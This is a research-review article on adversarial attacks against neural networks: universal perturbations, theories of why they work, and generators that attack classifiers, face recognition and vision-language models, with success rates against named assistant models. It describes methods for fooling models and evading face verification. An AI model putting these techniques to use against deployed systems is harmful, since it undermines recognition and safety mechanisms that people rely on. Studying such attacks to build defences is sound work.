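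Curvature removes the problem with the sign, because an image can cross a boundary that curves around it by moving in either direction. Suppose v is a direction parallel to the boundary at the point nearest the image. In the plane that contains the image, that point and v, suppose also that the region with the image's label lies inside a disc of radius 13, and that the image is 1 unit inside the disc's edge. Moving the image along v in either direction takes it to the edge of the disc after √(13² − 12²) = 5 units, so it must reach the boundary by then. If the boundary were a straight line, moving along v would never reach it.

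The paper's second theorem assumes an m-dimensional subspace in which, around nearly all images, the boundary curves this way along most directions. A universal perturbation then exists with a length of roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, where κ measures the curvature. The normals no longer have to share a subspace. The proof draws vectors at random from the curved subspace, so the theorem also gives a method for making universal perturbations.

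Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the method on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10 images. They used 100 images to find the directions along which the boundary curves most on average, then drew random vectors from the space these directions span. The vectors were a fifth as long as random noise must be to fool the network on most images, and they fooled it on nearly 85% of the validation set. The 2016 algorithm achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled the network less often.

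This is good evidence against an account based only on flat decision boundaries. With two classes and a flat boundary, no image can be misclassified under both v and −v. A random draw is equally likely to produce either, so the average fooling rate could not exceed 50%. The limit is looser with ten classes, but 85% is far above 50%.

The evidence for ImageNet networks is more limited and consists of cross-sections of the decision boundary. CaffeNet's boundary curves strongly along its universal perturbation and is nearly flat along random directions, although the 2016 algorithm does not use curvature. Most of the curved directions found on CaffeNet were also curved on VGG-16, which would help explain why perturbations transfer between networks. The many directions in the subspace would also explain why a network retrained on a few perturbations remains vulnerable to others.

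*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) also found that images largely share their curved directions. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* summarises that work as showing that a network uses these same directions to classify accurately, so its accuracy and its vulnerability are related. If so, a designer could not remove the vulnerability to universal perturbations without losing some accuracy.

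*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that most of the energy of universal perturbations lies in the shared directions of high curvature, but that how easily an image can be attacked depends on its distance to the boundary, not the boundary's shape. Researchers observe a link between distance and curvature in neural networks, but it does not hold for classifiers in general. Networks with the common ReLU activation are piecewise linear, so their boundaries consist of flat pieces, and "curvature" has to mean how the boundary bends across many of them.

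### Patterns that disturb a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, studied how a perturbation changes the outputs of a network's hidden layers, whereas decision boundaries describe only its final answer. If fᵢ(x) is the output of layer i, a small perturbation δ changes it by approximately Jᵢ(x)δ, where the Jacobian matrix Jᵢ(x) contains the rate at which each output of the layer changes with each pixel. They looked for a single δ within the budget that makes these changes as large as possible over a batch of images. This δ is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians.

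For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, the matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, so Khrulkov and Oseledets used a version of the power method that avoids building it. The method computes how the layer would respond to a trial pattern, maps that response back to the pixels, rescales the result and repeats.

Besides the 60% fooling rate on VGG-19 mentioned earlier, the method reached 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50 using 64 images, within the usual L-infinity limit of 10. With 16 images, it reached 56% on VGG-19. It disturbs an early layer without using labels or a decision boundary, so this is evidently one way to make a universal perturbation. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later added a limit on the number of pixels that may change.

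The size of the disturbance is a poor guide to the fooling rate, however.

| Layer used to compute the pattern | Singular value | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| VGG-19, first convolution of block 3 | 1,275 | 33% |
| VGG-19, third convolution of block 3 | 3,064 | 52% |
| ResNet-50, first convolution | 60 | 44% |
| ResNet-50, an early activation layer | 16 | 34% |

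Khrulkov and Oseledets acknowledge this for layers within a network but see rough agreement between networks, with VGG-19 ahead of VGG-16 in both measures. Their tables contradict this, because VGG-16 has the larger singular value on all four layers listed for both networks. It matters which features a pattern disturbs, and later layers may amplify some disturbances and suppress others.

Many of the patterns look like the images that most strongly activate edge detectors, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the patterns ruin the network's ability to find edges. Since most networks learn to detect edges, this could also explain why the patterns transfer between networks. After the attack, the network's top label usually had a fairly low probability, as one would expect if the pattern mainly destroyed evidence rather than supplying strong evidence for another class.

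### The pattern as the feature, the image as noise

Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the network may respond mainly to the added pattern, while the photograph may serve as background. This reverses the usual description, which matches what people see, of a photograph with faint noise on it.

They compared three lists of class scores: one for the photograph alone, one for the perturbation alone and one for their sum. A correlation of 1 between two lists means that the scores rise and fall together across all 1,000 classes. To check the measure, they added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and classified the sums with VGG-19. In 445 cases VGG-19 gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these it was the photograph whose scores correlated more highly with those of the sum.

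Zhang and colleagues then added a universal perturbation with the target "sea lion" to a photograph. The network's scores for the sum correlated strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with its scores for the photograph alone. An untargeted universal perturbation also outweighed the photograph, but less clearly. When the perturbation was one that PGD had computed for that photograph, the scores for the sum correlated more strongly with those for the photograph, and the network responded to the perturbation alone as it would to noise, yet the label still changed. They conclude that a per-image perturbation forms features only in combination with its own image.

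The account explains why unrelated photographs work nearly as well as ImageNet for computing a universal pattern, because the images only have to provide a varied background. It doesn't explain why such a faint pattern can affect a network's output more than the photograph does. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, later work by the same group attributes this to networks' strong sensitivity to fine, high-frequency detail.

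Images cannot act as pure noise in every universal attack. Weng and colleagues describe an attack by Benz and colleagues that optimises a fixed pattern to make the network assign a chosen label to images of one class, while leaving its predictions for other classes unchanged. Such a pattern can work only if the network still detects some of what the photograph shows.

### Telling the explanations apart

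The explanations overlap, and more than one may be right. A direction along which many boundaries curve may also be the direction that adds a strong feature. According to the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* proposes a similar idea, that the curved directions allow universal perturbations to behave like features.

Reversing the sign of a pattern would help to separate these explanations. If a flat boundary explains the attack, −v should mostly fail on the images that v fools, whereas if curvature explains it, both should work. A singular vector is defined only up to its sign, so under the linear approximation v and −v disturb a layer equally. A pattern that works by adding sea-lion features should no longer produce the label "sea lion" when reversed, though it might still cause other errors. The random draws on LeNet come close to this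 test and favour curvature, but they cover only one small network.

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports tests that are more relevant to the idea of features. The tests used targeted perturbations, a ResNet-18 network and ten broad classes made from ImageNet. When shifted by more than eight pixels, per-image perturbations succeeded only 10% of the time, which is chance level, while universal ones still worked to some extent. The researchers also cut random squares out of the universal patterns and tested each one alone. The most effective squares were those in which a person could best recognise the target class. Both results fit the view that a universal pattern contains features of its own.

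Another experiment measured how much information a perturbation contains about the target class. The researchers gave each training image a new label at random and added a perturbation that pushed the original network towards that label. The photograph did not help predict the new label, so a second network trained on these images could learn only from the perturbations. This second network correctly classified 74.5% of ordinary test images when trained with per-image perturbations and 23.2% when trained with universal ones.

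The change from one kind to the other was gradual. When the researchers computed each perturbation on a group of images, accuracy was 57% to 61% for groups of two to eight, 34.3% for 16 and 21.8% for 32. A perturbation for a single image can use many faint cues that happen to work on that image, while one that has to work on dozens of images can apparently use only a few strong cues.

Networks may share those strong cues less than the edge-detector explanation suggests. In the same study, targeted universal perturbations transferred less well than per-image ones, even to another ResNet-18 with different starting weights.

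### Do image-conditioned generators use the image?

Because one fixed pattern can work on many images, a generator that receives the image may still learn to produce roughly the same output every time. This happened with Baluja and Fischer's ATNs that add a perturbation, but not with those that redraw the image. One network trained to get images classified as "soccer ball" put what looked like part of a ball in the lower left corner of every image. The training run was short, and these networks might have varied their output more with longer training.

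Longer training does not always fix the problem. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) examined two later generators, LTP and BIA, which learn to push an image's middle-layer features away from their original values. Both produced nearly the same circular texture for every photograph. In the VGG-16 layer that LTP attacks, 424 of the 512 channels hardly changed, and the eight that changed most all responded to similar circular textures. Nakka and Alahi therefore trained separate generators for separate channels.

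GAP allows a more direct comparison because Poursaeed and colleagues trained both versions. The table shows the share of labels changed in untargeted attacks and the share of images or pixels that received the chosen label in targeted attacks.

| Attack | L-infinity budget | Universal | Image-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untargeted | 10 | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19, untargeted | 10 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
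| Inception-v3, untargeted | 10 | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Inception-v3, targeted, mean of ten classes | 10 | 52.0% | 89.1% |
| Street scenes, chosen label map | 5 | 79.5% | 87.0% |
| Street scenes, chosen label map | 10 | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| Street scenes, chosen label map | 20 | 97.2% | 98.2% |

On VGG-16, GAP's generator did worse with the image than without it. Later, stronger fixed patterns widened the gap. An image-conditioned attack can in principle always match a fixed pattern, so GAP's generator was far from the best solution. It may have ignored the image or used it badly.

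The targeted results are the best evidence that a generator can benefit from seeing the image. The difference also appears for single classes (63.6% against 95.0% for "knot", and 62.2% against 90.6% for "teapot"), so an easier choice of classes does not explain it. On street scenes, the advantage was largest at the smallest budget, possibly because adapting to the image helps most when the generator can change little. However, the universal pattern was already so successful at the largest budget that little improvement was possible.

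GAP's universal patterns were weak on VGG-16. If they are also weak on Inception-v3, stronger patterns would reduce the difference in this comparison. The untargeted result on Inception-v3 may also be partly due to a difference in the training loss.

Poursaeed and colleagues report observations that support both sides. Their untargeted image-conditioned generator "converges to simple patterns" that work on most images, yet the perturbations also contain features of the photographs. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, say that their generator adapts its perturbation to each input. Its design makes this possible, but we can't infer from the design alone how much it adapts.

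A swap test would settle the question for any particular generator:

1. Run the generator on a set of new images and save the perturbation for each. For a generator that redraws the image, subtract the original from the output.
2. Add each perturbation to its own image, clip the result to valid pixel values and measure the fooling rate.
3. Shuffle the perturbations so that every image receives one made for a different image, and measure again.

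If the two rates are equal, the generator is in effect producing universal perturbations. If the second rate drops to that of random noise, each perturbation works only on its own image. Swapping perturbations between images of the same class, and then between classes, would also show whether the generator responds to the individual photograph or only to the kind of object in it.

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for one image also work on others. They took the DeepFool and FGSM perturbations for one randomly chosen image, scaled them to various lengths and added them to every image in the validation set. At a length of 2,000, both fooled CaffeNet on far fewer images than the universal perturbation, which fooled it on 85%.

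The evidence on image-conditioned generators is less direct and consists of pictures, activations and overall success rates. Comparing a generator with a separately optimised fixed pattern, as Hussain and colleagues did for faces, shows which attack is stronger but not how much the generator's output depends on its input. This dependence matters in practice because an attacker whose generator passes the swap test with no loss could save one of its outputs and add it to every later image without running the network again.

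## 2019 to 2026: images and models the generator was not trained on

Papers on generators use "unseen" for three situations. The images may be new photographs of the same kind as the training set, as when a generator trained on ImageNet's training images attacks ImageNet's validation images. The images may come from another domain, such as paintings, X-rays or close-ups of birds. Or the target may be a model whose gradients were not used to train the generator. Many experiments change two or three of these at once, so a single success rate doesn't show which change lowered it.

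Generators remain almost fully effective on new photographs of the same kind when the target is the network used in training. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2021) trained generators on ImageNet against five classifiers and tested them on 5,000 validation images with a perturbation budget of 10. Against the classifier used in training, GAP changed an average of 98.7% of labels and their own method changed 99.6%. Using more than about 5,000 training images hardly raised the fooling rates.

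### Paintings and comics as training images

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators on pictures quite unlike the photographs they later attacked. In their method, which later papers call CDA (cross-domain attack), the generator takes an image and outputs an altered one, clipped to the L-infinity budget. They call the method "instance-agnostic", but the generator's output depends on the input image.

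As in GAP, a frozen classifier supplies the gradients. The difference is in the loss. Let z(x) be the classifier's raw class scores for the clean image, z(x′) its scores for the altered image, and y the label of the clean image. GAP's loss depends on z(x′) alone, whereas CDA maximises the "relativistic" cross-entropy

CE(z(x′) − z(x), y),

which compares the two sets of scores. It grows when the score for y falls relative to its value on the clean image and the other scores rise.

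Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a clean image the scores (5, 1, 0), and the generator has not yet changed the image. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the first class a probability of 0.976, and its gradient with respect to that class's score is only 0.024 in size. The relativistic version uses the differences from the clean scores, which are (0, 0, 0), so the probability is one third and the gradient is 0.67, about 27 times as large. Once the generator has changed the scores to (2, 3, 0) and the image is misclassified, the gradients are much closer, at 0.74 for ordinary cross-entropy and 0.99 for the relativistic version.

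Ordinary cross-entropy therefore concentrates on images that already fool the classifier, the same problem that led Shafahi and colleagues to cap the loss for each image. The 2019 paper emphasises the relativistic loss's larger gradients, but its optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients anyway, so the more even weighting of images may matter more. For a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four other networks by 7 to 9 percentage points, for example from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121.

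Changing the training images had little effect. Generators trained against VGG-16 on paintings, comics or ImageNet changed 99.6% to 99.8% of that network's labels on ImageNet photographs. But VGG-16 had been trained on ImageNet, so its gradients contained a lot of information about the target domain.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues also removed this advantage by using a surrogate trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The table shows how often the resulting generators changed the labels that ImageNet classifiers assigned, at a perturbation budget of 10.

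| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |

When the generator was trained on X-rays with a surrogate that specialized in X-rays, it was only about 4 points better than noise on two of the three networks. The paper's conclusion gives success rates of about 88% and 72% for attacks without knowledge of the target's data, but these were measured at a perturbation budget of 32, where Gaussian noise alone changed 61% of VGG-19's labels.

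### From class scores to textures

LTP, the method of Nakka and Salzmann, ignores the classifier's final scores. It picks one layer l in the middle of the network and trains the generator to maximise

‖fₗ(x) − fₗ(x′)‖²,

the squared distance between the layer's activations for the clean and altered images. The argument for a middle layer comes from comparing what different networks detect. Layers near the input respond to colours and edges, and disturbing them takes larger perturbations. Layers near the output respond to whole objects and depend on the network and its task. In between, many networks detect similar textures, so a pattern that disturbs these features in one network is likely to disturb them in another.

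Nakka and Salzmann trained LTP on four kinds of images, using each of five ImageNet classifiers in turn as the surrogate. The table gives fooling rates on ImageNet photographs at a budget of 10, averaged over the five surrogates.

| Training images | Same network as in training | The four other networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.6% | 86.8% |
| Comics | 99.4% | 88.6% |
| Paintings | 99.0% | 85.0% |
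| Chest X-rays | 82.7% | 56.7% |

Training on comics or paintings again worked about as well as training on ImageNet. Training on X-rays lowered the success rate by 17 points on the surrogate and 30 on the other networks. Even when trained on ImageNet, the generator did worse on the other networks than on the surrogate, though the drop was smaller than for the older methods. CDA and GAP, also trained on ImageNet, averaged 76.5% and 73.5% on the other networks, while all three methods were nearly perfect on the surrogate.

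The choice of surrogate made a large difference. LTP generators trained on ImageNet against DenseNet-121 fooled the other four networks on an average of 94.9% of images, compared with 71.6% for those trained against VGG-16.

A second experiment helps separate the effect of the images from the effect of the surrogate's training. It used the chest X-ray classifier, which has the same architecture as DenseNet-121. The next table compares this classifier with the ImageNet version of DenseNet-121 by LTP's average fooling rate over the same five ImageNet targets.

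| Surrogate trained on | Generator trained on comics | Generator trained on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.5% | 55.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 70.3% | 60.4% |

With comics, an unsuitable surrogate lowered the rate by 22 points. The ImageNet surrogate had no advantage with X-rays, even though it was one of the five targets. LTP disturbs whatever features the training images activate, and X-rays probably activate few of the texture features that matter in photographs. The two surrogates were attacked at different layers, which may explain some of the difference.

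LTP also worked against object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. On clean pictures, four detectors averaged 62.7 out of 100 in mean average precision, the usual accuracy score. LTP generators trained against ImageNet classifiers lowered this average to 9.3 at a budget of 16, compared with 14.5 for GAP and 14.4 for CDA.

### Attacks on other classification tasks

In the experiments so far the target was always an ImageNet network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, reversed the direction. Their attacker has ImageNet and a network trained on it, while the target sorts other images into other classes. All the attacker can do at test time is feed the new images to the finished generator. Their method, BIA, minimises the cosine similarity between the middle-layer features of the clean and altered images:

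fₗ(x) · fₗ(x′) / (‖fₗ(x)‖ ‖fₗ(x′)‖).

Unlike LTP's distance, BIA's cosine similarity ignores the overall strength of the features. If an attack changes two activations from (3, 0) to (9, 0), the squared distance is 36 but the cosine similarity is still 1, so the change does not improve BIA's objective. Changing them to (0, 3) instead gives a squared distance of only 18 but lowers the similarity to 0, the minimum for activations that are never negative.

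With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10, BIA reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.8% to 57.4%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 22.5%, but on house-number digits it fell only from 96.0% to 90.4%. Average accuracy over four such tasks was 85.4% on clean images, 66.0% after CDA and 59.9% after BIA.

BIA worked better against networks that distinguish species of birds, models of cars or types of aircraft. These tasks use large photographs, which resemble ImageNet's images more than CIFAR's tiny images or pictures of house numbers do. Accuracy averaged over nine networks fell from about 91% to 51%.

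Zhang, Li and colleagues also tried two additions. The first randomly shifts the brightness and contrast of the training images to imitate other collections. This reduced average accuracy on the first four tasks from 59.9% to 57.3%. The second gives more weight to the parts of the picture where the layer's channels respond strongly on average. It made almost no difference on those four tasks, but it reduced accuracy on the birds, cars and aircraft from 51% to 40.7%.

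### One generator for each channel

Because LTP and BIA mostly disturb only a few of a layer's channels, Nakka and Alahi gave each of NAT's generators a single channel j to disturb. NAT maximises

‖fₗʲ(x) − fₗʲ(x′)‖²,

which is LTP's loss restricted to that channel.

They trained a generator for each of the 512 channels in one VGG-16 layer, using about 3% of ImageNet. Each generator took 15 minutes to train, for a total of 128 hours. They then ranked the generators by how well they fooled a held-out network, DenseNet-121, and trained the best 40 on the full dataset. The next table gives average fooling rates on 41 ImageNet models at a budget of 10, with VGG-16 as the surrogate for every generator.

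| Target models | GAP | CDA | BIA | LTP | NAT, best-ranked generator | NAT, ten generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 59.2% | 60.9% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient models | 27.2% | 34.2% | 32.7% | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% |
| 7 transformers | 16.0% | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.5% | 25.0% | 44.9% |

(A transformer splits the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, while a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels.)

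In the last column, an image counts as fooled if any of its ten altered versions changes its label. The column before it applies to an attacker who gets one try or can't see the target's answers. In that column, NAT still beat every older method on average in all three groups, but it changed only one label in four on the transformers. On ViT-B/16, a standard transformer, it changed 18.0% of labels, slightly fewer than BIA's 19.2%.

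NAT gets some outside information from the held-out network, DenseNet-121, which was also one of the 41 targets. When Nakka and Alahi repeated the selection using only VGG-16, the fooling rates with 40 generators fell by at most about 2 points. They don't report the same check for a single generator, where the ranking matters most.

NAT's lead in the bird, car and aircraft tests is less secure. With one generator, it reduced the nine target networks to 40.9% accuracy. Nakka and Alahi compare this with 50.9% for the basic form of BIA, but Zhang, Li and colleagues had already reached 40.7% with their weighted version, using the same surrogate and budget.

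### One protocol for many attacks

Most of these comparisons come from the inventors of one of the methods compared. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks, including seven that use generators, on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16. They measured success as the target's error rate on the altered images. Of the seven generator attacks, LTP had the highest average success rate over eight ordinary networks and five defences, at 75.1%, followed by CDA, which they call CDTP, at 69.6%. They did not test BIA or NAT.

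The following table compares three generators with three per-image attacks. I-FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. MEF searches for perturbations that still work when altered slightly. OPS, the strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark, averages gradients over many random transformations and perturbations. DSVA is a generator trained on the features of two transformers. The first column shows the average across VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and the second shows the average across four models with transformer layers.

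| Attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, per image | 29.3% | 12.3% | 39.7% |
| MEF, per image | 93.6% | 81.6% | 47.6% |
| OPS, per image | 98.7% | 94.8% | 60.9% |
| CDA generator | 97.8% | 60.8% | 42.1% |
| LTP generator | 99.0% | 78.9% | 41.1% |
| DSVA generator | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.5% |

LTP matched the best per-image attack on the convolutional networks but was clearly worse on the transformers. Generator papers often compare their methods with older per-image attacks that transfer poorly, which makes the generators look stronger than they do in this comparison.

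The adversarially trained network in the last column misclassified 39.7% of the I-FGSM images, even though I-FGSM hardly transfers to anything. Most of those errors must be ones the network makes anyway, and LTP and CDA added almost none. Nakka and Salzmann had found the same with a ResNet-50 trained on PGD examples, whose error rate LTP raised by only 3.3 points at a budget of 16. Naseer, Khan and colleagues had more success against weaker defences, fooling three networks from an earlier kind of adversarial training on 65% to 75% of images at the same budget.

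Even with a shared protocol, the generators may not all have been trained against the same surrogate network. Wang and colleagues normally use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but DSVA and two other generators did 18 to 22 points better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, so those three were probably trained against other networks.

The surrogate and the budget can matter more than the method. LTP fooled the transformer Swin on 94.1% of images in this benchmark but on only 17.9% in Nakka and Alahi's experiments. They used a budget of 10 instead of 16, and their surrogate was VGG-16, the weakest of the five surrogates that Nakka and Salzmann had compared. Differences in the models and the success measure may also have contributed. NAT's 25% on transformers therefore reflects a difficult setup, and a better surrogate might raise it considerably.

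Making an unseen model give a chosen answer is harder. In 2021, Naseer and colleagues did this for 32.6% of ImageNet images by transferring a generator's output from a VGG-19 network to a WideResNet. Their success rate was about four times that of the best earlier generator and 16 times that of an iterative per-image attack.

### Models that link images and text

Some vision-language models, such as CLIP, map pictures and captions to embeddings, with matching pairs close together. Others describe a picture or answer questions about it. An attack on either kind has to change how the model interprets the picture.

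C-PGC, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, trains a generator to make universal perturbations against these models. Its contrastive loss pushes apart matching pictures and captions, which the models were trained to bring together. ARG-Attack, from 2026, also targets these models but optimises its universal perturbation directly, without a generator.

AnyAttack, pre-trained on a very large image set, takes a target picture and generates a perturbation meant to make other pictures look like the target to the model. Its input does not include the picture to be altered, so its output for any one target is a universal perturbation.

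In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested AnyAttack against six vision-language models and measured a success rate of 0.4%, compared with 53.4% for their own generator, SPARK. SPARK takes both pictures as input, so it has more information. The AnyAttack result is also weak evidence of how the method performs in the setting it was designed for, because the rate is so close to zero and was measured by the developers of a competing method.

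### SPARK

SPARK tries to make a model describe a source picture as if it were a chosen target picture. The generator receives the source picture and the target's embeddings t from three frozen image encoders. It starts from random noise and improves the perturbation in several passes through the same network. Pass k computes

h ← h + G(x, t, tanh(h), k), and then δ = ε · tanh(h).

Here x is the source picture, h is a list of unrestricted numbers and G is the network. As in NAG, the tanh keeps the perturbation δ within the budget ε, which is 16 levels. During training, the loss after each pass measures how far the altered picture is from the target in the encoders' final embeddings and in some of their intermediate layers. The attacker needs the encoders' gradients only for training.

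The targets are six open models with up to 15 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Each writes one sentence about the altered picture and one about the target picture. A separate language model then rates the similarity of the two sentences from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a success. Sentences that score near 0.5 may share only the main subject. Using a different model as the judge can also change the success rate, which rose from 72.6% to 82.4% when Shahgir and colleagues had a second model rate the same captions from a stronger gradient attack.

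SPARK was trained on 800 ImageNet classes and tested on new photographs from those classes, on 200 classes left out of training, and on ObjectNet, a collection designed to be hard for recognition models. The table includes two gradient attacks that optimise each pair of pictures for 300 steps using the same encoders. Computation is measured in trillions of operations per picture.

| Attack | Computation | Known classes | Unseen ImageNet classes | ObjectNet |
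|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK, one pass | 0.16 | 42.2% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| SPARK, four passes | 0.37 | 53.4% | 40.8% | 19.9% |
| SPARK, six passes | 0.52 | 54.9% | 42.8% | 20.7% |
| MPCAttack, 300 steps | 56.1 | 48.5% | 44.7% | 31.6% |
| PRAFAttack, 300 steps | 57.0 | 61.6% | 58.8% | 43.0% |

Much of SPARK's success comes from its repeated passes. A wider network that used about as much computation in a single pass reached 43.7% on known classes, compared with 53.4% for four passes through the smaller network.

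With four passes, SPARK needs about 150 times less computation than MPCAttack and has a higher success rate on known classes, but a lower one on unseen classes and ObjectNet. PRAFAttack has a higher success rate than SPARK on all three sets.

The gradient attacks also show how much of SPARK's decline comes from harder pictures. PRAFAttack, which starts afresh for every pair, keeps 95% of its success rate on the unseen classes and 70% on ObjectNet, while SPARK with four passes keeps 76% and 37%. The extra loss comes from having done the optimisation in advance on other pictures, though part of it may come from how Shahgir and colleagues paired the classes. Each source class had one fixed target class, so the test on known classes used new photographs but class pairs already seen in training.

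The drop was even larger when Shahgir and colleagues shrank or clipped SPARK's perturbations to fit a new budget of 8 levels. At most 5.3% then succeeded on known classes. A generator trained for that budget from the start reached 22.1%, close to PRAFAttack's 22.5%.

The 150-fold saving also excludes SPARK's training, which took about 13 quintillion operations. An attacker would have to alter roughly 235,000 pictures before SPARK used less computation overall than MPCAttack.

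Shahgir and colleagues mainly propose SPARK as a starting point for gradient attacks. Starting from SPARK's output, PRAFAttack reached a 63.4% success rate on known classes after 50 steps, slightly above the 61.6% it reached after 300 steps from random noise. A version of PRAFAttack with five encoders, also started from SPARK's output, succeeded on 36.8% of pairs against GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% against Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% against Claude Opus 5.5. Without SPARK, the rates were 3 to 5 percentage points lower, so most of the success came from the gradient attack. Shahgir and colleagues did not test SPARK alone on these three models.

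Another method, from May 2026, saves time by predicting the gradients instead of computing them, at the cost of a lower success rate.

### Which kind of "unseen" costs most

For untargeted attacks on classifiers, switching to an unfamiliar model can reduce the success rate most. LTP trained against VGG-16 changed 99.3% of that network's labels on new photographs, but an average of only 15.5% on seven transformers. Training on comics or paintings instead of ImageNet lowered the success rate by less than 2 points on average. Training on chest X-rays lowered it far more, and by more than switching between the five convolutional networks in the same study. Still, an attacker can usually avoid unsuitable training images, because ordinary photographs are easy to collect, but can't choose the target's architecture.

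SPARK's results may be an exception to this ranking. All its targets are unseen models, yet it succeeds on about half of the image pairs from known classes. On ObjectNet, its success rate falls by nearly two thirds. Shahgir and colleagues give no success rate for the encoders used in training, so the drop caused by unseen models can't be compared directly. But a generator that must imitate a particular picture has to use the details of both images, and it seems to depend much more on familiar kinds of images than a generator that can add the same disruptive texture to every photograph.

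## 2021 to 2026: fixed masks and fast generators against face recognition

Most of the generators described so far learned to make a classifier choose a different class from a fixed list. Face recognition has no such list, so the attacker has to change the face's embedding instead.

### Moving an embedding

*AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019) points out that earlier GAN-based attacks relied on the class probabilities from a classifier's last layer. Face recognition systems don't use that layer when they compare faces, because the number of people isn't fixed.

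Let F be the network that turns a face into an embedding. A dodging attack usually maximizes the cosine distance between F(x + δ) and F(x). An impersonation attack minimizes the distance between F(x + δ) and F(y), where y is a photograph of the target person. Neither objective requires names or labels for the people pictured.

The first objective is only a stand-in for what the attacker wants, as an example with two-dimensional embeddings shows. Suppose the embedding of a traveller's photograph points at 0°, that of the passport picture at 20° and that of a stranger at 90°, and the system accepts any pair up to 60° apart. If the attack turns the traveller's embedding to 50°, it is 30° from the passport picture and the system still accepts the pair. Turning it equally far the other way, to −50°, puts it 70° from the passport picture, so verification fails, but identification still succeeds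 because the stranger is farther away, 140° from it. At 85° the embedding is 65° from the passport picture and 5° from the stranger, so both fail.

When the photograph is unaltered, the distance between F(x + δ) and F(x) is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction. A gradient attack therefore has to start from a slightly altered picture, such as one with random noise added.

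### Generators that read a face

In *Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network*, Song, Wu and Yang (2018) trained a generator called A3GN for impersonation. According to Deb and colleagues, it needs at least five photographs of the target, both in training and in use. Their own generator, AdvFaces, takes one photograph of the attacker for dodging, plus one of the target for impersonation. Its training combines an embedding loss with a discriminator and a penalty on the size of the change, much as AdvGAN does for classifiers.

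Deb and colleagues trained AdvFaces against a single recogniser, FaceNet, and tested it on people from a different dataset. Dodging succeeded in 99.7% of comparisons on FaceNet, 64.5% on the unseen recogniser ArcFace, and 83.0% and 60.7% on two commercial products. Impersonation succeeded in only 20% to 24% of comparisons. The rate was just 20.9% even on FaceNet, where PGD reached 76.8%, so poor transfer can't be the main reason for the low success rates. Making a face match one particular person is apparently much harder for a generator than stopping it from matching its true identity.

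AdvFaces concentrates its perturbations around the eyebrows, eyes and nose. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) credits this focus for AdvFaces producing higher-quality images than FGSM and PGD. But the comparison is uneven, because the two gradient attacks evidently changed the pictures far more and would have produced better-looking images under a tighter limit on perturbation size. On the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, the dodging images from AdvFaces scored 0.95, while those from PGD and FGSM scored 0.29 and 0.25.

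### One pattern for every face

In 2020 Vakhshiteh and colleagues observed that most attacks on face recognition still computed a new perturbation for each image, although universal ones would be easier to use. Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021), in *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*, developed a universal perturbation for people who store photographs online but don't want the service to recognise the faces. It was meant to let owners still recognise their pictures and remove the perturbation later.

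They trained three small classifiers on the same ten celebrities and used 200 photographs to find one pattern that fooled all three. The loss depends on class scores, as in the attacks on ImageNet networks, and could work here because the recognition models under attack also classified faces by celebrity.

The pattern δ is not simply added to the pixels. With pixel values x between 0 and 1, the altered value is

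x′ = ½ · tanh(artanh(2x − 1) + βδ) + ½,

where β sets the strength. If βδ is 0.5, a mid-grey value of 0.5 rises to 0.73, while a nearly white value of 0.95 rises only to 0.98. No value can leave the valid range, so the owner can reverse the formula and recover the photograph almost exactly.

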